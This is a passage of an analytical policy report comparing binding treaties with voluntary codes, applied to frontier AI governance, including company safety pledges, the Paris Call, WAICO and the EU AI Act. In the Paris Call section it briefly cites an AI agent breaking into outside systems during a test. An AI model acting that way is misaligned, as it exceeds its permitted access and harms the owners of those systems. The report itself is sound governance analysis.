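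The last premise is that a treaty still binds a state after the government that joined it leaves office. A new government that wants to leave SOLAS, for example, has to give at least a year's notice. Domestic policy can change much faster. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that one US executive order revoked the earlier orders that had set federal AI safety requirements. But a treaty protects against a change of government only after the state has joined. The United States sponsored the negotiations on the Law of the Sea, which lasted more than ten years, and then a new American administration rejected the result.

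### What binding form costs

According to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, negotiation and ratification gave the rules of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention credibility, and Uruguay relied on them to defend its tobacco controls in a legal dispute. The article also says that treaty negotiations can fail or produce a treaty that does not work, and that they are expensive while the benefits come much later.

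Some governments will accept a demanding text as advice but refuse it as law, as happened with Switzerland's amendment on nuclear safety. Negotiators who insist on a binding text may therefore lose members, or keep them by asking for less. Chayes and Chayes accept that essential parties may refuse strict rules if they doubt that everyone will comply, and that the agreement may be looser as a result. They add that a loose agreement can start more serious attention to the problem.

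Governments can partly offset the loss of members by including assistance in a treaty. Bernauer, Koubi and colleagues (2013) found that assistance provisions substantially increased participation. A poor country has less reason to stay out if richer members help pay for inspectors.

### A toy example of strictness and membership

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten countries each create 10 units of some risk, 100 in total. A strict treaty would cut each member's risk by 60 per cent, but only three countries join. A mild voluntary code would cut each follower's risk by 30 per cent, and nine countries follow it.

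Treaty: 3 × 10 × 0.6 = 18 units removed

Code: 9 × 10 × 0.3 = 27 units removed

The code removes more risk than the three-member treaty, although each country promises half as much under it. The treaty would need five members to overtake the code. This assumes that every country does what it agreed to. If the code's followers delivered less than two thirds of the promised cut, the three-member treaty would remove more risk.

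Now suppose that two large countries create 40 units each and eight small ones create 2.5 each, so the total is still 100. The result then depends mainly on what the large countries do.

| Large countries taking part | Strict treaty, three members | Mild code, nine followers |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 49.5 units removed | 29.25 units removed |
| One | 27 | 18 |
| Neither | 4.5 | 6 (only eight countries are left to follow it) |

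If both large countries would accept either text, the treaty is much better. If they would follow the code but refuse the treaty, the code removes 29.25 units and the treaty 4.5. If both would follow the code but only one would join the treaty, the results are nearly equal, at 29.25 units for the code and 27 for the treaty. The number of signatures is a poor guide in all these cases, since a treaty joined by both large countries and one small one covers more than four fifths of the risk.

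*The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes* models environmental treaties and measures each treaty's membership by its members' share of world economic output. The Convention on Biological Diversity scores 0.714 out of 1 because the United States has not joined. Economic output would be a rough measure for frontier AI, because the risks depend on where a few developers work.

The example also assumes that the members would not have made the same cuts without an agreement.

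### Whether good compliance is good news

Chayes and Chayes argue that no one can measure compliance in general. Iraq respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia for years but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no obvious way to express that record as a percentage. They assume that states tend to comply, on the grounds that this assumption is useful to people who want to improve treaties.

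Chayes and Chayes argue that governments seldom break treaties deliberately. More often the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to carry it out, or social and economic conditions change in ways the government cannot control. They therefore recommend technical and financial help, better ways to settle disputes, and openness about what each party is doing. They consider sanctions costly and doubt their legitimacy, since only powerful states can impose them alone. In their view, a treaty does not need strict compliance from everyone, only enough to protect the interests it serves.

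Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good but argue that this may not show that treaties change conduct. Governments rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect members to break. The paper illustrates the problem with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts about as many mistakes at fifteen of their concerts as at fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The cuts may still have done harm, because her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

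Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty needs little enforcement because states gain little by cheating.

Their tariff model illustrates why deeper treaties are harder to sustain. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to reduce them. Each can gain by raising its tariff again, but only until the other raises its own in retaliation. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal, so the retaliation has to last longer to deter cheating. Two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent retaliation could not sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including how much the countries value future gains, but the general pattern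 is enough to support the argument.

The aviation and shipping audits found missing laws and too few qualified staff, which supports Chayes and Chayes on the causes of breach. But a lack of capacity can itself be a choice, as when a government collects fees from a large ship registry and does not hire surveyors. The dispute over the Swiss amendment fits Downs and colleagues better, because the United States had the capacity to upgrade its reactors but resisted a duty that would have required expensive changes.

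The two accounts may fit different problems. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA*, a review of research on environmental treaties, calls a problem benign when states want the same outcome and malign when their interests conflict. Help and openness should be enough for a benign problem, such as agreeing on a common distress signal, but are less likely to be enough when an upstream country profits from polluting a river that another country drinks from.

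### What the statistics show

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, combined the existing quantitative research on treaties. They searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies estimating the effects of treaties among more than two countries. Their statistical analysis used 82 of these, with 199 estimates covering 53 treaties.

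The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and trade, so the researchers converted each estimate into a Z-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty). They then compared six policy areas and tested whether particular features of treaties were associated with better results.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The researchers found no measurable effect overall for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. In these five areas, treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, did better. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, that mechanisms for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. That result favours Downs and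 colleagues over Chayes and Chayes, although the analysis did not test financial or technical help, which Chayes and Chayes also recommend.

Treaties seem to have their main effect before they bind anyone, which counts against the view that legal force is what matters. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that studies of signing found much larger effects than studies of ratification, even though a signatory has almost no duties under the treaty. Studies of entry into force found no effect. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing change what governments regard as normal. But governments often change their laws before they ratify, so the prospect of a binding duty could also produce the early effect. The pooled estimates cannot distinguish the two explanations.

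Selection is a serious problem for all these comparisons, because states decide which treaties to join. The Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with the most harmful effects, including more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may have signed it for diplomatic rewards. If so, the poor results reflect the kind of government that joined as much as the treaty's effects. The finding on enforcement has the same weakness, because states may accept sanctions only for agreements they already value highly and might have kept without them.

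Some outcomes are also much harder to measure than others. Customs offices record trade every day, while a safety treaty may exist to prevent an accident that happens once in several decades. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties may have shown no benefit because researchers have not studied them rigorously enough. The Z-statistic reflects the strength of the evidence that an effect exists, not only the size of the effect, so a tiny effect in a very large dataset can score higher than a big effect in a small one.

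The researchers reduced the common risk of choosing comparisons after seeing the results. Their published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, already included comparisons of policy areas and enforcement mechanisms. It listed "naming and shaming" as a form of enforcement, alongside fines and legal penalties, whereas the later summary gives sanctions and expulsion as examples. The definition of enforcement matters for safety rules. Port inspectors detain ships, not countries, and ICAO warns other governments about weak regulators without punishing anyone, so it is unclear whether either practice would count.

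The analysis's main limitation is that it does not compare treaties with voluntary codes. A treaty with no measurable effect may still do better than a code would have done. Researchers have examined the World Health Organization's voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports interviews in four high-income countries four years after the code's adoption. Most informants had seen no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result, and a first round after eleven months had found much the same. This is discouraging for voluntary codes, but it covers only one code and relies on what informants could remember or attribute to it.

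Later modelling has not filled the gap. The environmental model that weights members by economic output estimates what a treaty could achieve, assuming that states fully comply.

### Promises by AI companies

Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

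In May 2024, around the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for handling severe risks from their models. Four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. All three Chinese signatories were among the eight that had not, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks against criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

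| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
| What they scored | Published evidence of conduct at 16 companies | The text of 12 frameworks |
| Criteria | 30, yes or no | 65, weighted, each from 0 to 100% |
| Median | 50% | 18% |
| Mean | 53.3% | 19% (calculated from the company scores) |
| Lowest and highest | Apple 13.3%, OpenAI 83.3% | Cohere 8%, Anthropic 34% |

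Scores varied widely between the White House promises. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which they already had commercial reasons to do. On protecting model weights, eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9 per cent, which does not match the companies' individual scores.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. As Downs and colleagues would expect, companies did best on promises that required little beyond what they would have done anyway.

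Wang and colleagues also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 per cent. The leading developers may have had more safety staff and more to publish. Some promises hardly applied to the other companies, since a company that does not develop its own models has few model weights to protect.

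The Seoul scores are lower partly because Stelling and colleagues used a higher benchmark, the established practice of industries that have had decades to develop it. Even so, a company that copied its peers' best provision on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI, where they did the study, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

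These percentages do not measure how safe the companies are. A zero from Wang and colleagues means they found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments at face value, so a company could earn credit for a promise and then break it. They point out that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's testing, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. They also checked whether a framework described a process without judging the quality of that process.

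Access to internal documents would solve only part of this problem. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that compliance with commitments may be hard to measure and "highly open to interpretation". If a company's framework commits it to pausing development "as appropriate", two honest reviewers could disagree about whether the company has complied.

Neither study can show that the promises changed anyone's conduct. Both scored companies only after they had signed, with no comparison group of similar companies that had not signed. Companies that were already cautious may have been more willing to sign, or to publish more. The scores also cover companies' promises, and governments have different means and motives for keeping an advisory code.

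### Promises that change, and laws that begin to apply

A company can rewrite a voluntary commitment whenever it likes. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers the latest company ratings from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds.

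*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments through twelve revisions of seven companies' frameworks. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For example, Google DeepMind removed a numerical example, a doubling of the pace of progress, from a threshold about AI that speeds up AI research. If the 173 new commitments are also counted as changes, the share of loosening changes falls to 48 per cent, and new and strengthened commitments make up the rest.

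Companies often did not tell readers what they had changed. Zhu found that, in the eight revisions that came with an explanation, companies did not identify 64 per cent of significant changes on a strict reading and 30 per cent on a lenient one. On the strict reading, they left out 70 per cent of the weakenings and 52 per cent of the strengthenings. The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern, because language models did much of the coding and nobody else independently checked Zhu's decisions.

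Laws on AI safety are now taking effect, which allows some early comparisons between voluntary commitments and legal requirements. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reports that Chinese companies had stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators, because Chinese law requires content labelling and incident reporting. The three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published the frameworks they promised. This suggests that binding rules change conduct more, although labelling content is much easier than writing a framework for catastrophic risks.

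The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five leading developers published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, but that some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. The deadlines may have prompted the companies to publish more detail without adding many commitments.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since 1 January 2026, allows a rough before-and-after comparison. It requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks. Zhu found that companies' own accounts of their revisions failed to identify 60 per cent of significant changes in three revisions before that date and 67 per cent in five revisions after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference. But the law does not require companies to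 list every commitment they have altered, so a company can comply without identifying the ones it has weakened.

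## The AI instruments that exist and how binding they are

Governments and companies have produced many AI texts and institutions since 2023, and most of them deal with something a frontier safety standard would contain, such as testing, incident reports or outside audits. The table grades the main ones on obligation, precision and delegation to third parties, the three dimensions used by Abbott and colleagues. The grades are rough judgements about the texts and do not measure compliance.

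| Instrument | Who takes on commitments | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | Companies that choose to follow it | Low | Low | Low |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | Low | Low | Low |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 2026 | Six companies | Low | Low, except for its dates | Low |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Nine states and about ten companies | Low | Low | Low |
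| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Nobody | None | Low | Low |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members | Low | Low | Low |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | 38 signatory states | High, but about membership | Low | Low |
| ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI | Organizations that adopt it | Low | High on procedure | Medium |
| EU AI Act, rules for frontier models | Companies that supply models in the EU | High | Medium | High |
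| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Companies that sign | Low, but linked to the Act | Fairly high | Medium |

Only the EU AI Act combines legal duties for frontier developers with an authority that can enforce them. The Council of Europe's AI convention is also binding in form, but it has not taken effect because too few states have ratified it.

### Pledges by companies

The Seoul commitments include a promise that is stricter than most laws. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it reduced them. It also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

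But each company chooses its own thresholds. It is supposed to take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate", but nobody can overrule its choice. The text also lets companies change their methods as the science develops. A company could therefore technically keep its promise by setting a threshold its models are unlikely to reach.

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, issued the Hiroshima code in October 2023 as voluntary guidance for developers of advanced AI. Its eleven actions include testing models before and after release, sharing information about incidents and protecting model weights. Each government may apply the code in its own way. Since 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has asked companies to answer a common questionnaire about how they follow the code and has published the answers.

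The questionnaire resembles the national reports under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but companies have no duty to answer it, and there is no follow-up meeting where others question their answers. Political interest may also be fading. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the G7 updated the questionnaire in May 2026, but that the leaders' own texts from their June summit in Évian, France, did not mention the process.

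The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a pledge by American companies to the American government. ("Super intelligence" is now the Trump administration's official term for AI.) On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the one-page text with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), each company agreed to four measures:

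- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including the risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent external auditor that assesses them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems

In December the White House added dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to announce by then how they will put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

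These dates are the most precise part of the accord. In January, anyone will be able to ask whether all six companies have an auditor. But the accord does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standard they apply, and their reports go to the company's board. Classification societies also work for the shipowners who pay them, but under SOLAS the flag state remains legally responsible for the survey. The accord gives no government that role.

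Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, and its only reference to law is that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A company that breaks it could still face some legal consequences in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public about their products. The accord covers only the companies that signed it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

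The accord also binds no state, including the United States. A later administration could abandon it without giving notice to anyone.

### The Paris Call

States and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. About 50 people took part by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

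The signatories commit to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and tools. They also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build in ways to shut models down, "including during training and internal use". That last promise matters because a model can cause harm before its developer releases it, as when an agent breaks into outside systems during a test.

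Much of the Call's wording is softer. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a developer that admits no outside evaluators now could argue that it does not have to start. The signatories recognize the value of sharing information on serious incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits.

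Its strictest-sounding clause commits the signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but national authorities establish or recognize those standards. A country with no standards for frontier models can keep the promise without writing any. SOLAS has the same weakness where it requires equipment to be "to the satisfaction of the Administration", but it at least binds the flag state to appoint surveyors and issue certificates.

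Published copies of the Call differ in their signatories and wording, which also shows how informal such texts are. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. In the Canadian copy, the signatories agree that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy and the French one, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add verification. A treaty has a custodian who keeps the authentic text, partly to prevent such uncertainty.

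Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre on law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against anything in the Paris Call, but that it would never work without regulators to follow up on it. "Never" is too strong, because voluntary codes can lead to binding ones, as IMO's code on dangerous goods did. But IMO had a permanent committee to revise its codes and a treaty to attach them to, and the Paris Call has neither.

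### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can make rules, and the resolution that created them limits both to non-military AI.

The panel has 40 members from all the UN's regions and a three-year mandate. It is to produce a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. Its chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel's first report, in July 2026, found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. It also found that methods for controlling AI agents lag behind what the agents can do. The chairs made no recommendations, because they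 thought doing so would politicize the panel's evidence.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with all 193 UN members invited alongside companies, researchers and campaigners. Most groups that sent in views beforehand put safety first. Only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack the staff, computers or skills to use and regulate AI. An institution that offered only safety rules might attract few governments. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, but the General Assembly has not mandated any later session.

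Some leaders want a UN institution with more authority. On 21 September 2026 President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Twenty-two leaders endorsed it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, and the president of the European Commission. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports three requests:

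- Developers should publish safety protocols, test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore a new institution to write standards, make verification possible and convene governments once models pass agreed thresholds of capability.

An institution with those powers would score higher on delegation than any existing international AI body. But the call itself does not create such an institution, define the thresholds or require any country to accept verification, and "explore" is one of the weakest verbs a drafter can use. Britain, France, China and the United States did not endorse it.

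UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had supported the idea, asked governments at a conference in Barbados on 23 November to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News. A Secretary-General can propose this but cannot oblige any government to negotiate. "Framework" could mean a framework convention or a non-binding declaration. In either case, his description of it as "principles-based" suggests general duties rather than exact tests.

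The year he allowed is short for a treaty. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Chernobyl explosion, but it required little of them until they had an accident, whereas a duty to admit evaluators would apply from the first day.

### The network of AI safety institutes

Several governments have set up institutes that test advanced models. Ten members, including Britain, the EU, Japan, Kenya and the United States, formed an international network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes run joint tests and compare their methods. The Paris Call mentions the network as a way to make results more comparable between countries. This may be its most useful role, because two regulators that test the same model with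 the same method have more reason to trust each other's results.

The international network of AI safety institutes is not based on a treaty and cannot require developers to hand over models. Its member institutes often depend on agreements with companies for access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which succeeded the country's AI safety institute, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI dating from 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

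A US executive order of 2 June 2026 created another voluntary channel for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or approval. Tanner and colleagues note that it does not mention testing directly, gives the lead to the Treasury and security agencies, and leaves unclear whether the access will connect to the Center's evaluations. The United States could withdraw from the network, or close its institute, without breaking an international obligation.

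### What the World AI Cooperation Organization binds its members to do

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 states signed the agreement establishing it on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Neither the United States nor any EU country signed. Eight more states, including Iran, Tanzania and Vietnam, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and the total later reached 38.

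The WAICO agreement is a treaty, so it can create legal duties, but it mainly sets up an organization. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body, headquartered in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry's account mentions no duty to test models, report incidents, regulate developers or admit inspectors.

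Accounts of the organization's functions are just as general. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists harmonized technical standards, interoperability and support for open-source AI. Klerk, a Russian business site, adds technology exchange, aligned national strategies, and joint research and education. Members of an international organization usually also have to pay contributions and grant its staff certain immunities. These obligations are real but do not concern AI safety.

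The requirement that ships carry lifeboats comes from SOLAS, not from the convention that founded IMO, and a state can be a member of IMO without joining SOLAS. WAICO could likewise host negotiations on binding AI rules one day, or issue advisory standards that its members adopt. Members would have to agree separately to any binding rules unless the founding treaty lets a majority bind them, and no public description suggests that it does.

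The treaty's legal status was still changing in late 2026. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that in November China became the first of the 38 to approve it. Russian broadcaster Vesti reports that the Russian government accepted it later that month and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China. Klerk reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so it may have confused the two.

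WAICO has already held a summit in Beijing. *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, in the Tehran Times, reports that delegates there proposed new departments and called for fair access to computing power and models. This suggests that members were still deciding what the organization would do.

A government can join both WAICO and its rivals. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, in June 2026. It signed the WAICO agreement in July, and its leader endorsed the call for control of frontier models in September. A government can easily take part in all three because none is known to require it to regulate an AI developer.

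### Technical standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write voluntary standards through committees of experts from national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI has published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI that requires an organization to assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records and audit itself. These requirements are written with "shall", but they apply only to organizations that choose to claim conformity. Independent certifiers can check whether an organization conforms, which is why the table rates the standard higher on delegation than a pledge. Anthropic obtained certification in January 2025.

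The certificate covers the company's management, and no model has to pass a test for the company to earn it. A developer could have complete records and clear responsibilities and still release a model that helps untrained people make a biological weapon. A companion document, ISO/IEC 23894, gives advice on managing AI risk and also lets the organization decide how much risk is acceptable.

European standards could have more legal force. European standards bodies write "harmonized" standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed under EU law to meet the legal duties it covers. The standard remains voluntary, but following it is the easiest way to show compliance. This is a weaker form of incorporation by reference than the one in SOLAS, which makes the dangerous goods code compulsory.

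In 2023, the European Commission asked European standards bodies for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring or medical devices. The bodies fell behind, and they opened the first major draft, on quality management, for public comment only in October 2025. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU has since postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months. The request did not cover the Act's duties for frontier models, whose developers rely instead on the Code of Practice.

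### What the EU AI Act requires of frontier developers

The AI Act is a regulation, a kind of EU law that applies directly in every member state. National parliaments do not have to write it into domestic law, which removes one of the reasons maritime rules diverge. The Act also applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, including foreign companies. Port states use the same leverage when they require ships from states outside SOLAS to meet SOLAS standards.

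The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Their developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that use the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties.

Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is not that capable, and the Commission may add models trained with less computation to the group.

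The developer of such a model must do four further things, under Article 55:

- evaluate the model with methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure

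The duties in Article 55 are binding, and an open-source licence does not remove them. But phrases such as "state of the art" and "adequate" do not specify which tests a developer must run or what result should stop a release. Article 55 is not much more precise than the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but the Commission can interpret its phrases and act on that interpretation, whereas no one can do so for the nuclear convention.

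The Act does not cover AI for military, defence or national security purposes, or research and testing before a model goes on the market. It is unclear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes under certain conditions, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer that kept its strongest model in-house could use this passage to dispute whether the duties apply, although the risks of theft or loss of control exist without a commercial release.

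### How the Code of Practice helps show compliance

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how AI providers can meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency and copyright, and a chapter on safety and security that applies only to models with systemic risk.

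Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework for managing risk and sends it to the AI Office. It examines each model for at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It defines levels of risk in advance, tests the model against them, and goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. Before placing the model on the market, it sends the AI Office a report explaining its decision. Independent outside evaluators normally test the model too, unless, for instance, the developer cannot find a qualified one.

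The Code is most precise about incident reporting. Where the Act says "without undue delay", the Code requires an initial report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for some other serious harms. The Code is less precise about acceptable risk, because each developer defines its own levels, as under the Seoul commitments. But a developer that signs the Code has to justify its levels to a regulator.

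Signing the Code is voluntary. Article 55 allows a developer to rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonized standard exists. A developer that does not sign must show compliance by other adequate means. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests, for example, comparing the developer's measures with those in the Code, and warns that the developer may receive more requests for information. The Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

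Shipping rules work much the same way, requiring a ship's cargo-securing manual to be "at least equivalent" to IMO's advisory guidelines. In both cases the detailed text is advisory, but anyone who ignores it must prove that their alternative is good enough. Following the Code gives less certainty than holding a certificate, however, because it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

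The first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with many smaller companies. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had refused in July, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list. Meta and the Chinese developers still have to obey the Act for any model they place on the EU market, but they must prove compliance another way.

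### Who enforces the Act, and from when

The European Commission has exclusive power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. National regulators therefore cannot reach different judgments about the same model, the way port inspectors in different countries can about the same ship.

The Commission can demand documents and information, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the developer's interface or to the source code. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice of the EU can review the fines.

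| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, including by fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses, after the 16-month postponement |

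For the first year, the Commission could not punish developers for breaking their legal duties. It has now had that power for four months, which is too short a time to tell how strictly it will use it. It will probably have difficulty enforcing the Act against a foreign developer that has no office in the EU and publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. The Act requires such a developer to appoint a representative in the EU, but if the developer ignored the Commission, a fine would be hard to collect and copies of the model would remain in circulation.

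### What the United States and China have joined

Pledges by a country's companies do not bind its government, so the table separates the two where they differ.

| Instrument | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code | Government endorsed it through the G7 | No |
| Seoul commitments | More than half the signatories are American companies | Three companies signed |
| White House Accord | Government and six companies | No |
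| Paris Call | Government did not sign; Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did | No |
| Call by 22 leaders | No | No |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Takes part at working level | Takes part |
| Network of safety institutes | Founding member | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | No | Founder and host |
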